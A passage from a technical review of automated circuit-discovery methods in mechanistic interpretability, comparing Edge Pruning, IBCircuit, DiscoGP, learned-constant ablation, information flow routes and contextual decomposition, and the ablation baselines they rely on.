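| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

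Choosing at random between the two names would give a KL divergence of about 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits had failed at this size. Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows with the number of prompts because the number of training steps is fixed. With 200 prompts, it trains on each one many times, and with 100,000 it trains on most of them once.

In another experiment that bears on completeness, Bhaskar and colleagues removed each of a circuit's edges in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full model. Every edge that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit. But removing some edges slightly disturbed the circuit and had no effect on the full model. They suggest missing backup components as one possible cause. An OR circuit that keeps only one input behaves this way.

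### A circuit in a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model from Meta. It is about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small and has 3.87 million edges. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". The prompt contained an instruction in one setting and three worked examples in the other. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 processors.

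| | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Circuit found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Circuit found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Comparing accuracy makes the circuits look slightly closer to the model than they are. With the instruction, the first circuit's accuracy is less than three points below the model's, but the two give the same answer on only 90 per cent of the prompts. The circuit gets some prompts right that the model gets wrong, which partly offsets the prompts that only the model gets right.

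The circuits are also still hard to interpret because of their size. Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small part of one, a pair of heads that seem to link each "and" or "or" to the values on either side. They did not test this interpretation with interventions.

### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson's search method, uniform gradient sampling, changes how the masks are drawn. Each edge has a learned number θ, an estimate of the probability that the edge belongs in the best circuit. With w = θ(1 − θ), the method sets the edge's mask on each prompt to

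- a random value between 0 and 1, with probability w
- exactly 1, with probability θ − w/2
- exactly 0, with probability 1 − θ − w/2.

Apart from the size penalty, only the random values in the first case are used to update θ. Because these are spread evenly over the range, the average slope they give equals the full effect of switching the edge on:

∫₀¹ (∂L/∂z) dz = L(z = 1) − L(z = 0)

For min(2a, 1), the average slope is 1, which is correct. EAP-IG also averages slopes, but it moves the whole prompt from corrupted to clean. Here, most of the other edges are either on or off, in proportions that reflect the current state of the search. This method also gives more weight to undecided edges, since w is 0.25 at θ = 0.5 but only 0.09 at θ = 0.9.

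The search still drops one of the OR's inputs. The average slope of f with respect to a's mask is 1 − θ_b, so keeping a adds less to f as the probability of keeping b rises.

On IOI with corrupted prompts, uniform gradient sampling found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL gap of 0.220. This circuit had 52 per cent fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable gap, and the best ACDC circuit of comparable size had nearly twice the gap. Li and Janson also ran a hard-concrete search over edges, which is close to Edge Pruning. Uniform gradient sampling beat this search, ACDC and EAP at every circuit size on both IOI and Greater-Than. The 385-edge result is not comparable with those of Bhaskar and colleagues, who used different IOI sentences and built their corrupted prompts differently.

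### Masks on nodes and neurons

Edge masks become resource-intensive in large models because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) returned to masking nodes, but at several levels at once: whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads, and single neurons. Dropping a block also drops everything inside it. As in Edge Pruning, each node's output is a blend of its clean and corrupted values, but the method doesn't need a list of earlier outputs.

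For GPT-2 small, this took 350 seconds and 6.3 GB of memory. Edge Pruning needed 33 GB and EAP 73 GB, although EAP's figure is high partly because Haider and colleagues loaded the whole dataset as one batch. Overall, they report using 3 to 11 times less memory than earlier methods. Their times for EAP and Edge Pruning match those reported by Bhaskar and colleagues to the second, so the speed comparison may mix different hardware. Using less memory let Haider and colleagues search Llama-3.1-8B on a single 40 GB processor.

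The circuits have fewer parts than those from Edge Pruning but follow the full model less closely:

| Task | KL, Edge Pruning | KL, node pruning | Heads removed, Edge Pruning | Heads removed, node pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.169 | 0.466 | 43% | 76% |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.070 | 0.337 | 72% | 78% |
| Greater-Than | 0.044 | 0.048 | 75% | 94% |

Counting heads favours node pruning, because a head in an Edge Pruning circuit counts as removed only if it has lost all its useful connections. The higher KL may partly reflect the training loss, which also rewards a clear margin for the right answer whether or not the full model has one. On Greater-Than, the search kept only nine heads, along with a large MLP in layer 0 and activity in layers 8 to 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had located the comparison in those later layers by hand.

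Haider and colleagues use a lenient rounding rule that keeps a node if its mask is more likely than not to be above zero. With their settings, the rule rounds a mask with θ = −1.5 up to 1, although its median value during training is only about 0.01.

Node masks identify the parts of a circuit but not which parts exchange information. Haider and colleagues suggest combining node masks with edge masks, and found that a later round of edge pruning removed a few more percentage points of the edges.

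### Pruning models trained to be sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, up to about 999 in every 1,000. As a result, each neuron has only a few connections. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set loss on each task.

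Gao and colleagues use very fine nodes, such as individual neurons, attention channels, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. They switch these on and off with masks of exactly 0 or 1, trained with straight-through gradients. The baseline is each node's mean over the training data, so the search needs no corrupted prompt. They also tried hard-concrete masks but could not get better results from them.

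The learned masks gave much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient attribution, at every target loss. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, since the team used 256 pruning runs to find good settings for each combination of model and task. The search still left some nodes that contributed almost nothing, which they removed by hand from the circuits they studied closely. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string.

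Much of that simplicity comes from the sparse models. The same pruning gave circuits about 16 times as large in an ordinary dense model with the same overall loss. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, so the result does not transfer directly to large models in use.

Some problems remain at the final step even with masks of exactly 0 or 1. After training, Gao and colleagues search for the number of nodes that exactly meets the target loss, which sometimes differs a good deal from the number reached during training. The resulting circuits often give badly calibrated probabilities, so the team rescales and shifts the final logits, though they say they are unsure whether this is justified in general.

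### The search and the baseline are separate choices

Joint optimisation can still depend on corrupted prompts, because the second term of the blend, (1 − z)·ỹ, needs a value for ỹ. Any baseline can supply that value. Edge Pruning takes it from a corrupted prompt on GPT-2 but uses zeros on compiled models, where it recovered both reference circuits perfectly. Li and Janson ran uniform gradient sampling with four baselines. Among other joint methods, DiscoGP uses zeros and IBCircuit uses noise.

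| Search | Corrupted prompt | Other baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Path patching, ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, AtP*, relevance patching | ACDC with zeros; ACDC and EAP with means or resampled values; patching with Gaussian noise |
| Joint | Edge Pruning, multi-granular node pruning, uniform gradient sampling | Subnetwork probing (zeros), Edge Pruning on compiled models (zeros), DiscoGP (zeros), pruning of weight-sparse models (means), IBCircuit (noise), uniform gradient sampling (means, resampled values or learned constants) |

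Methods lower in the table handle interactions between edges differently, but they still miss information that the clean and corrupted prompts share. If y_j equals ỹ_j, the blend is the same for every mask value, so the size penalty pushes the mask to zero no matter how much the model depends on the edge.

Gao and colleagues encountered this problem in a task where the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so replacing activations with those from the other prompt would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. In early experiments, such replacements made good scores easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying on inspection. Replacing activations with their means over the training data exposes that part, because the means do not contain the right name.

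Haider and colleagues defend corrupted prompts for joint searches. They argue that with zeros or means, gradient descent may find a new solution to the task among the remaining parts instead of the mechanism the model normally uses. A corrupted prompt supplies evidence for a wrong answer, so the circuit must contain the parts that distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Cao and colleagues' scores on a random BERT show that the worry is reasonable, at least when the search rewards correct answers and sets weights to zero. But corrupted prompts don't rule out new solutions either, since the search still chooses freely among thousands of combinations. Removing the finished circuit from the otherwise intact model is a more direct check. When Gao and colleagues did this, task performance collapsed, so the full model does depend on the nodes their search had selected using means as the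 baseline.

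## Replacing corrupted prompts with noise, learned constants or zeros

A joint search can get its baseline without a second prompt in at least three ways. IBCircuit draws random noise, Li and Janson's optimal ablation learns one constant vector for each component, and DiscoGP uses zeros. Their designers claim that these methods find better circuits and need less preparation. Most of their comparisons change both the search and the baseline, so it is hard to tell where an improvement comes from.

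### IBCircuit's objective

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, start from the information bottleneck, a general principle for compressing data. It looks for a summary Z of some data D that retains as much as possible about a target Y and as little as possible of everything else:

Minimise −I(Y; Z) + β · I(D; Z)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and β sets the weight on compression. Bian and colleagues put the model's whole computation graph G in place of the data and the circuit C in place of the summary:

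Minimise −I(Y; C) + β · I(G; C)

Y is now the full model's output. Nobody can compute either term exactly for a language model, so they replace each with a bound:

- *Lower bound on I(Y; C):* −(1/N) Σ [KL(y‖y_C) + H(y)], summed over N prompts, where y is the full model's output and y_C the circuit's. The entropy H(y) is constant because the model's weights stay fixed. Raising this bound therefore means lowering the KL divergence, as in Edge Pruning.
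- *Upper bound on I(G; C):* KL[q(C|G)‖p(C)]. Here q is the distribution of the circuit's internal values given the model's values on a prompt, and p is a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt.

The loss is the KL divergence between the outputs plus β times the second bound. For that bound to make sense, the circuit's values have to be random, which is where the noise comes in. Each component's output h passes through a gate:

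ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)ε, with ε drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ²

The mean and variance are computed from the component's values over the current batch of prompts. The weight λ is a learned mask value between 0 and 1.

The node version has one gate for each attention head. The edge version has one for each edge, so component i receives Σ_j [λ_ji·h_j + (1 − λ_ji)·ε_j] from the earlier components j. Gradient descent adjusts all the gates together. The researcher then picks a circuit size k and keeps the k heads or edges with the largest λ.

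### The penalty for keeping a component

For a single number in a component's output, the second bound works out as

−ln(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² − 1]/2 + λ²(h − μ)²/(2σ²)

The average of (h − μ)² over the prompts is σ², so the average penalty simplifies to −ln(1 − λ) − λ(1 − λ):

| λ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty | 0.015 | 0.44 | 2.21 | 4.60 |

A simple penalty proportional to the sum of the mask values rises by the same amount for each extra tenth of an edge. The penalty here barely rises for the first tenth, but grows without limit as the gate value λ approaches 1. The search can therefore settle on intermediate gate values. A head with λ = 0.1 may have helped a little during training, but it drops out of the circuit when the researcher keeps only the top k.

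The formula in the main text of *IBCircuit* is different, and it cannot be right as printed:

−(ln A)/n + (A² + B² − 1)/(2n), where A = −Σ(1 − λ_i) and B = Σ λ_i(h_i − μ_i)/σ_i

Every λ is below 1, so A is negative and has no real logarithm. Deleting the minus sign doesn't fix the formula, because the sums are also in the wrong place. In their appendix, Bian and colleagues first derive the correct version, which adds up a separate term for each component, but then move the sums inside the logarithm and the squares. With λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, the separate logarithms add up to 3.00, while the combined one gives −ln(0.6) = 0.51. In B, a positive deviation in one component can also cancel a negative one in another, so that two well-preserved components add nothing to the penalty. The printed formula is undefined at every setting of the gates, so the experiments must have used something else, presumably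 the separate terms or something similar.

Bian and colleagues also prove that, when both terms have equal weight, the objective limits how much information the circuit retains about parts of the model unrelated to the output. They weighted the terms equally for node circuits but used weights from 0.01 to 1 for edge circuits, so the guarantee doesn't cover all of their edge circuits.

### IBCircuit's results

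The main experiments used GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than. For nodes, Bian and colleagues compared IBCircuit with ACDC, attribution patching and the node version of subnetwork probing. For edges, they compared it with ACDC and EAP.

| Test | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the hand-found heads | Better than the other methods | Worse than ACDC |
| Circuits with few nodes | Higher logit difference than the other methods | Worse than ACDC |
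| Circuits with many nodes | Lower logit difference than the other methods above 90 nodes | About equal to ACDC above 70 nodes |
| Edge circuits | Better than ACDC and EAP | Better than ACDC and EAP |

The weaker result for large IOI circuits matters little. Their logit difference was still around 4, already above the full model's average of 3.56, so a higher value would not have made them more faithful. The edge results on Greater-Than are the most impressive, because even with very few edges, the probability of valid years exceeded that of invalid years by more than 50 percentage points and the KL divergence stayed below 0.15.

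Bian and colleagues suggest that small node circuits do badly on Greater-Than because the task has no single right answer. This is doubtful, since the loss compares whole output distributions without using a right answer, and the edge version did well on the same task.

They also removed or replaced parts of the method:

- Without the information penalty, agreement with the hand-found IOI circuit was slightly worse. Without the KL term it was much worse, as one would expect, because nothing then ties the circuit to the model's output.
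- Raising the weight on the penalty gave sparser circuits with a higher KL divergence.
- Hard-concrete masks in place of the smooth gates did better on Greater-Than below about 45 nodes, as measured by the difference in probability, and worse above that.
- The size penalty from subnetwork probing, in place of the information penalty, did about as well below 20 nodes and clearly worse at larger sizes.

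Bian and colleagues give little weight to the smallest circuits because all the variants had a high KL divergence at that size. That is reasonable if the aim is to preserve the model's behaviour, but people have the best chance of understanding small circuits.

None of these variants keeps the gates and replaces the noise with means or corrupted prompts, so the experiments don't show what the noise contributes. In the edge comparison, ACDC and EAP both score edges one at a time, so IBCircuit's advantage over them could come entirely from the joint search. A comparison with Edge Pruning, which also searches jointly, would have been more informative.

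The largest test used IOI on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 2,235,025 edges. Bian and colleagues compared IBCircuit with EAP and EAP-IG on circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges, or 1.3 to 3.1 per cent of the total. They report a logit difference comparable with one method's and better than the other's, but they write "EAP" for both. Presumably IBCircuit matched EAP-IG and beat EAP. The test shows that IBCircuit runs on a larger model, but not that it outperforms the better gradient method there.

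### The argument for holistic discovery

Bian and colleagues call their approach holistic, and their case for it has three premises:

1. The parts of a circuit work together, so testing each part separately misjudges them.
2. The values that patching inserts are often unlike those the model normally produces.
3. Researchers have to design new corrupted prompts for every task.

They conclude that one should learn all the gates together, with noise as the baseline.

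The point about interaction is sound, but it supports a joint search with any baseline, including the corrupted prompts that Edge Pruning and uniform gradient sampling can use.

Redwood Research had criticised zeros and means as unrealistic values. This criticism applies less to corrupted prompts, because the component really produces the values they supply. Gaussian noise matches the mean and variance of each number, but little else. Suppose a component always outputs +1 or −1, equally often. The matching noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so 38 per cent of its draws fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where the component's output never lies. Or suppose two heads always output the same number, which is positive as often as negative. If the noise is drawn separately for each head, their signs disagree half the time.

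The blend has the normal variance only when a gate is fully open or fully closed. Its variance is [λ² + (1 − λ)²]σ², which falls to half the normal variance at λ = 0.5. During the search, half-open gates therefore pass later layers values that are unusually close to the mean.

Noise can also miss a head whose output is the same on every prompt. Every IOI sentence, for example, calls for a name as the next word, and a head might signal this by outputting the same vector on all of them. The mean of its values is then that vector and the variance is zero, so the "noise" reproduces the head's normal output exactly, and the search can drop the head without changing the model's predictions. Corrupted prompts and task means have the same weakness.

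Designing corrupted prompts does take work, and IBCircuit's search avoids it, as do searches that use means, learned constants or zeros. But Bian and colleagues still used corrupted prompts to evaluate their circuits. They replaced everything outside a circuit with values from IOI sentences with arbitrary names, or from Greater-Than sentences with "01" as the start year. Their scores therefore depend on corrupted prompts, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

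IBCircuit's edge circuits scored higher than those of ACDC and EAP despite this mismatch. All three methods were tested with corrupted prompts, but ACDC and EAP had also searched with them, while IBCircuit had trained with noise. A circuit found with one baseline can evidently score well under another. But noise would be most useful on tasks for which nobody can write good corrupted prompts, and both of these tasks have well-established ones.

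The premises therefore support learning the gates jointly and avoiding corrupted prompts when they are hard to write, but they give no reason to prefer noise to other baselines that need no second prompt. When a gate is fully closed, its noise is independent of the prompt, so Li and Janson's proof shows that noise cannot leave a smaller average gap than the best constants for the same set of ablated components.

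### Learned constants around whole circuits

Li and Janson tested such constants on whole circuits by learning them at the same time as the masks. They then compared the best circuits that uniform gradient sampling found with each of its four baselines. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the gap with learned constants was

- 32 per cent lower than with corrupted prompts
- 62 per cent lower than with means
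- 88 per cent lower than with resampled values.

The other gaps are about 1.5, 2.6 and 8.3 times the gap with learned constants. The advantage of learned constants was even larger for smaller circuits, and they also gave by far the smallest gaps on Greater-Than.

These four figures come from separate searches, each using a different baseline. Li and Janson measured each circuit with the baseline used to find it, so a smaller gap could mean that the search found a better circuit or that the test was easier to pass.

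Li and Janson argue for the first reading using circuits that people had found by hand. The table shows how much the gap shrinks when a search chooses the edges instead. With learned constants, the searched circuit has as many edges as the hand-found one, and with the other baselines it has fewer.

| Baseline | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Learned constants | 29% smaller | 42% smaller |
| Corrupted prompts, means or resampled values | 84–85% smaller | 70–84% smaller |

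With learned constants, the hand-found circuits score nearly as well as any circuit of their size, whereas with the other baselines a search can find circuits that score several times better with fewer edges. Li and Janson argue that the hand-found circuits should score well on a good measure because people chose them by working out the mechanism, and that spoofing makes their scores too low with the older baselines.

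The argument is somewhat convincing, but it relies on the hand-found circuits as a standard. The IOI circuit failed its own completeness test, and its list of edges includes untested connections. Another possible explanation is that the constants adapt to whatever circuit they surround and improve weak circuits more than strong ones, which would narrow the difference between a hand-found circuit and the best one.

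### Whether the constants do part of the work

A constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about whether the answer is "Mary" or "John", but it can change how the remaining parts behave. For example, suppose two inputs a and b are always equal, both 1 on half of the prompts and both 0 on the other half. The circuit keeps a and ablates b. The table gives the average squared error in the output of an AND (ab) and an OR (a + b − ab).

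| Value in place of b | Error for AND | Error for OR |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value from a corrupted prompt that flips both inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learned constant | 0 (constant is 1) | 0 (constant is 0) |

The AND outputs a when b is fixed at 1, and the OR outputs a when b is fixed at 0. In each case, the fitted constant replaces b with the value that lets a alone determine the output. The AND normally uses both inputs, however, so an explanation that omits b leaves out half of what the component computes. Omitting b could still be considered correct, because the two inputs carry the same information and the model could have managed without b.

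This could happen in many places in a real model. In GPT-2 small, a head's output can vary in 64 directions and an MLP's in 768, so learning one constant for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs gives the search about 18,000 adjustable numbers. These could raise the scores of all names at once, or move later neurons into a range where they respond well to the remaining signals. Both would lower the KL divergence without adding any edges. Fitting the constants around randomly chosen circuits of the same size is one way to measure their contribution. If the gap fell by a similar factor there, much of the improvement would come from the fitting.

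Li and Janson also compared constants with noise using stored facts in GPT-2 XL. They used causal tracing, a form of denoising that first corrupts the tokens of the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restores one part of the network to see how much of the right answer's probability returns. They fitted the constants on 60 per cent of the prompts and tested on the rest. Before corruption, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6 per cent. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered this to 12.3 per cent, and replacing them with a constant, which unlike noise leaves no trace of the original subject, lowered it to 8.7 per cent.

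The constant also showed a larger difference between layers than noise did. Restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6 per cent of the lost probability with the constant and at most 20.2 per cent with noise. For groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average was 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise. The high peak should be treated with some caution, because Li and Janson fitted the constants to make the restoration as successful as possible. The low values in the middle layers are more persuasive, since the same fitting could have raised them.

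### Circuits that stand alone

DiscoGP sets everything outside the circuit to zero, without using a second prompt that could leak information or a fitted constant that could help the circuit. In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call the result a sheaf, which they define as a set of edges and weights that can still perform the task in isolation. They think a circuit is rarely worth finding if it cannot work by itself.

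DiscoGP learns a mask for every edge and another for every individual weight inside the heads and MLPs. Removing an edge deletes its term from the receiver's input, and removing a weight sets it to zero. The loss has three parts:

Loss = L_fidelity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse

- L_fidelity = −Σ ln p_sheaf(ŷ|x), where ŷ is the full model's own answer to prompt x. The sheaf should give the same answer, even if it is wrong.
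- L_complete = −Σ (1/K) Σ_k ln p_rest(y_k|x), where p_rest is the output of the model without the sheaf and y_1 to y_K are the possible answers. The rest of the model should have no preference among them.
- L_sparse is the average probability of keeping an edge plus the average probability of keeping a weight.

When there are two possible answers, the completeness term is lowest, at 0.69, if the rest of the model gives each answer a probability of one half. It rises to 1.20 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, whichever answer is right. The term therefore pushes the rest of the model towards random guessing rather than the wrong answer.

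This term favors keeping both inputs of an OR. If the sheaf includes only a, the rest of the model still has b and can do the task, so the loss is high. Edge Pruning and uniform gradient sampling lack this term and drop one of the inputs.

The term can still miss backup components when they depend on a shared component. Suppose that the output is c(a + b − ab), where c is a component that everything else needs. A sheaf with c and a works, and the rest of the model fails without c, so the sheaf passes the test even though it omits b. Chen and colleagues later found two sheaves for IOI that both pass this test but share only 4.1 per cent of their combined edges.

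### What DiscoGP found

Yu and colleagues tested several methods on GPT-2 small by setting everything outside each circuit to zero and measuring accuracy. The tasks included IOI, two kinds of grammatical agreement, and facts such as the capital of Canada.

| Method | IOI | Pronoun gender | Irregular nouns | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 51.6% | 83.3% | 62.7% | 1.0% |
| EAP | 58.3% | 89.3% | 60.0% | 0.9% |
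| Edge Pruning | 100% | 88.4% | 67.1% | 90.4% |
| Weight masks only | 98.4% | 97.1% | 94.3% | 91.8% |
| DiscoGP | 100% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 93.1% |

Guessing between the two names in IOI gives 50 per cent accuracy, so ACDC's circuit is close to useless when it runs alone. DiscoGP's sheaf was always right using only 2.03 per cent of the edges and 1.79 per cent of the weights.

The Edge Pruning figures for IOI may come from DiscoGP with edge masks alone rather than from the published Edge Pruning method. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists the same accuracy, KL divergence and share of edges for that DiscoGP experiment. If so, the search used zeros instead of corrupted prompts. Either way, the figures show that edge masks are enough for a working IOI sheaf.

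When DiscoGP's sheaf was removed, the rest of the model scored 49.2 per cent on IOI, the kind of drop the completeness term is designed to produce. But removing ACDC's circuit lowered the score to 50.6 per cent, even though that circuit could not do the task by itself. Setting a few per cent of the edges to zero may therefore be enough to break the behaviour, whether or not those edges contain the whole mechanism.

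Masking individual weights can also create an ability, a risk that appeared in Cao and colleagues' tests on a random BERT. DiscoGP doesn't train an output layer, but it chooses among far more weights than edges, so its search can more easily assemble a solution that the full model doesn't use.

### Whether zero is a fair replacement

Redwood Research, Wang and colleagues, and Conmy and colleagues had all objected that zero may be a value the model never produces. In the earlier version, Yu and colleagues reply that the usual alternatives remove too little. They ran GPT-2 on clean and corrupted prompts and compared the vectors that each edge carried, using cosine similarity:

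| Task | Mean | Corrupted prompt | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 0.878 | 0.907 | 0.582 |
| IOI | 0.943 | 0.996 | 0.597 |
| Facts | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.556 |

An edge ablated with a patched value can still carry almost its normal value, so Yu and colleagues conclude that tests with patched values are too lenient. They attribute the noisy results that Wang and colleagues reported with zeros to the circuit failing a stricter test.

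These cosine similarities are less informative than they seem. Even unrelated sentences score nearly 0.6, so the vectors share a large component that has little to do with the particular prompt. A small difference can also matter a great deal. For example, (22, 1) and (22, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.996, although the only number that distinguishes them has the opposite sign. A corrupted prompt can therefore leave most of a vector unchanged and still remove everything that identifies the right name.

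The table confirms that corrupted prompts leave much of an edge's value in place, and so may remove too little. But it doesn't answer the objection that zeros do additional harm. Li and Janson's results for single components on IOI indicate that they do, since a learned constant left a far smaller gap than zeros did.

The objection therefore applies more to failures than to successes. If a sheaf performs the task with everything else set to zero, the answer did not come from an outside value. But a circuit that fails under zeros may lack a necessary part, or the zeros may have disrupted the parts it has.

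Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation for ACDC's circuit. The edge-only version of DiscoGP kept all 12 MLPs, with more attention heads than ACDC in the lower layers and fewer in the middle and upper layers. In most layers, removing its heads from the full model reduced accuracy more than removing ACDC's. The researchers infer that both ACDC's circuit and the one Wang and colleagues found lacked essential components. However, the early layers also do processing that any sentence needs. Corrupted prompts leave this processing intact, whereas a search with zeros has to include the components that do it, and removing them would hurt many tasks besides IOI.

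Li and Janson's result for the hand-found IOI circuit supports the same conclusion. When learned constants replaced the ablated edges, that circuit came fairly close to the best for its size. Much of what it lacks may therefore be a suitable background value rather than information about the sentence. This evidence is indirect because Yu and colleagues ran ACDC's circuit alone, whereas Li and Janson tested the hand-found one.

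The two groups also measure success differently. Yu and colleagues use accuracy because a circuit for one task should not have to match the full model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. For IOI, a sheaf only has to give "Mary" a higher probability than "John", so it would pass even if it gave "the" a higher probability than either name. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the sheaf has restored it.

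## Tracing a circuit without removing anything

Replacing activations with zeros, noise or learned constants changes the model's computation, and it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the replacement itself. Some methods avoid this problem by leaving the activations unchanged. Every component reads a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can run the model on one ordinary prompt, store the terms of that sum and work out how much each contributed. This is harder for attention, layer normalisation and the MLPs, where the terms interact and the result can be divided among them in more than one way.

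### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace a prediction backwards through a graph whose nodes are the residual stream at each token position, after each attention block and each MLP. The edges are the attention heads, the MLPs and the residual connection, which carries the stream forward unchanged. If a node's vector is the sum y = z_1 + … + z_m, each term gets a share of the credit:

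proximity(z_j, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z_j − y‖₁, 0)

importance(z_j, y) = proximity(z_j, y) / Σ_k proximity(z_k, y)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For single numbers, the terms of 5 = 4 + 1 have proximities 4 and 1, so they get 80 and 20 per cent. The terms of 4 = 5 − 1 have proximities 3 and 0, so the positive term gets 100 per cent.

Ferrando and Voita's search starts from the final layer at the last token position. It keeps the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold τ, moves down to the nodes they come from, and repeats. They treat the attention weights as constants, which lets them split each head's output into one term per token position. The search needs a single forward pass, and on the indirect object identification (IOI) task it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

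The routes for IOI in GPT-2 small contained most of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found, plus several others that were active on nearly every prompt. This is expected because the formula measures how much of the whole vector a term supplies, regardless of the names. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head was active on corrupted prompts with unrelated names, these generic heads disappeared. *The Same But Different* (2024) used both information flow routes and path patching, and likewise found that information flow routes need no paired prompts but tend to give larger circuits with more generic components.

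Ferrando and Voita conclude from the subtraction that Previous Token heads are not specific to IOI, because they are equally active on both kinds of prompt. But a head can be equally active on two prompts while carrying different information on each. On the clean prompt, a Previous Token head passes on the name "John", which the second "John" can match. On the corrupted prompt, it passes on a name that never recurs. Patching detects this difference, which a count of how often the head is active would miss.

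Ferrando and Voita also compared two corrupted versions of Greater-Than. With "01" as the start year, the heads that researchers had linked to the comparison stayed about as important as on the clean prompt, since the model still has to rule out "00". With "00", those heads became less important. Ferrando and Voita take this as evidence that patching is fragile, but the evidence is indirect because they compared their own importance scores and did not repeat the patching.

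The method is most useful on ordinary text, because nobody knows how to write a corrupted version of it. In Llama 2-7B, Ferrando and Voita found that heads attending to the previous token and heads joining the pieces of a split word were among the most important in their layers. Some heads that hardly mattered on general web text were very important for addition.

### Contextual decomposition

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, follow one head's contribution forwards. They split its output into a relevant part β and an irrelevant part γ, then carry both through every later layer. A linear layer with weights W and bias b gives

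β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

and γ′ gets the remainder. The rule therefore shares out the bias in proportion to the size of the two parts. Attention is harder because it multiplies a query by a key, and each has two parts:

(β_q + γ_q)(β_k + γ_k) = β_qβ_k + β_qγ_k + γ_qβ_k + γ_qγ_k

Hsu and colleagues count only the product of the two relevant parts as relevant. Suppose the query is 1 + 2 and the key is 4 + 1, with the relevant part first each time. The full product is 15, and the method attributes 1 × 4 = 4 of it to the head. Removing the head's contribution would leave 2 × 1 = 2, a drop of 13. The drop is larger than 4 because it also includes the mixed products, 1 and 8, which each depend on both a relevant and an irrelevant part.

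S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers' queries at the end of the sentence, yet under this rule an S-Inhibition head at the last position gets no credit for turning attention towards "Mary". The model computes the key and value at "Mary" before it reaches the end, so both belong entirely to the irrelevant part. Hsu and colleagues still found three of the four S-Inhibition heads when looking for heads relevant to the Name Movers, presumably because the Name Movers also read something directly from the last position.

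To build a circuit, they score each earlier head s against each target node t:

R(s, t) = ‖β_t‖₁ / ‖γ_t‖₁

The search begins with the output as the target, adds the highest-scoring heads to the circuit, makes those heads the new targets, and continues backwards. Each decomposition takes about as much compute as one forward pass. The score ignores signs, which helps the method find Negative Name Movers.

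Hsu and colleagues used manually crafted examples in their experiments, although they say the method needs none. The starting split is β = A(x) − μ and γ = μ, where μ is the head's mean output over a set of prompts. For IOI they used the corrupted prompts with unrelated names, and for Greater-Than they used 100 prompts with impossible completions. The search also removes heads from the circuit, replacing their outputs with the same means, and checks whether the circuit's performance improves. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the split resembles choosing an ablation. As tested, contextual decomposition scores heads without patching but still depends on a baseline.

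### Features instead of heads

An attention head or MLP usually does several unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of whole components can be hard to interpret. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) built circuits from features instead. They studied a transformer of 1.2 million parameters that had learned to make legal moves in Othello, and trained dictionaries on the outputs of its attention layers and MLPs. Like the sparse autoencoders that Saadatinia and colleagues used, a dictionary approximates a vector as a weighted sum of a few active features, x ≈ Σ w_i d_i. One direction d_i might represent a move at a particular square.

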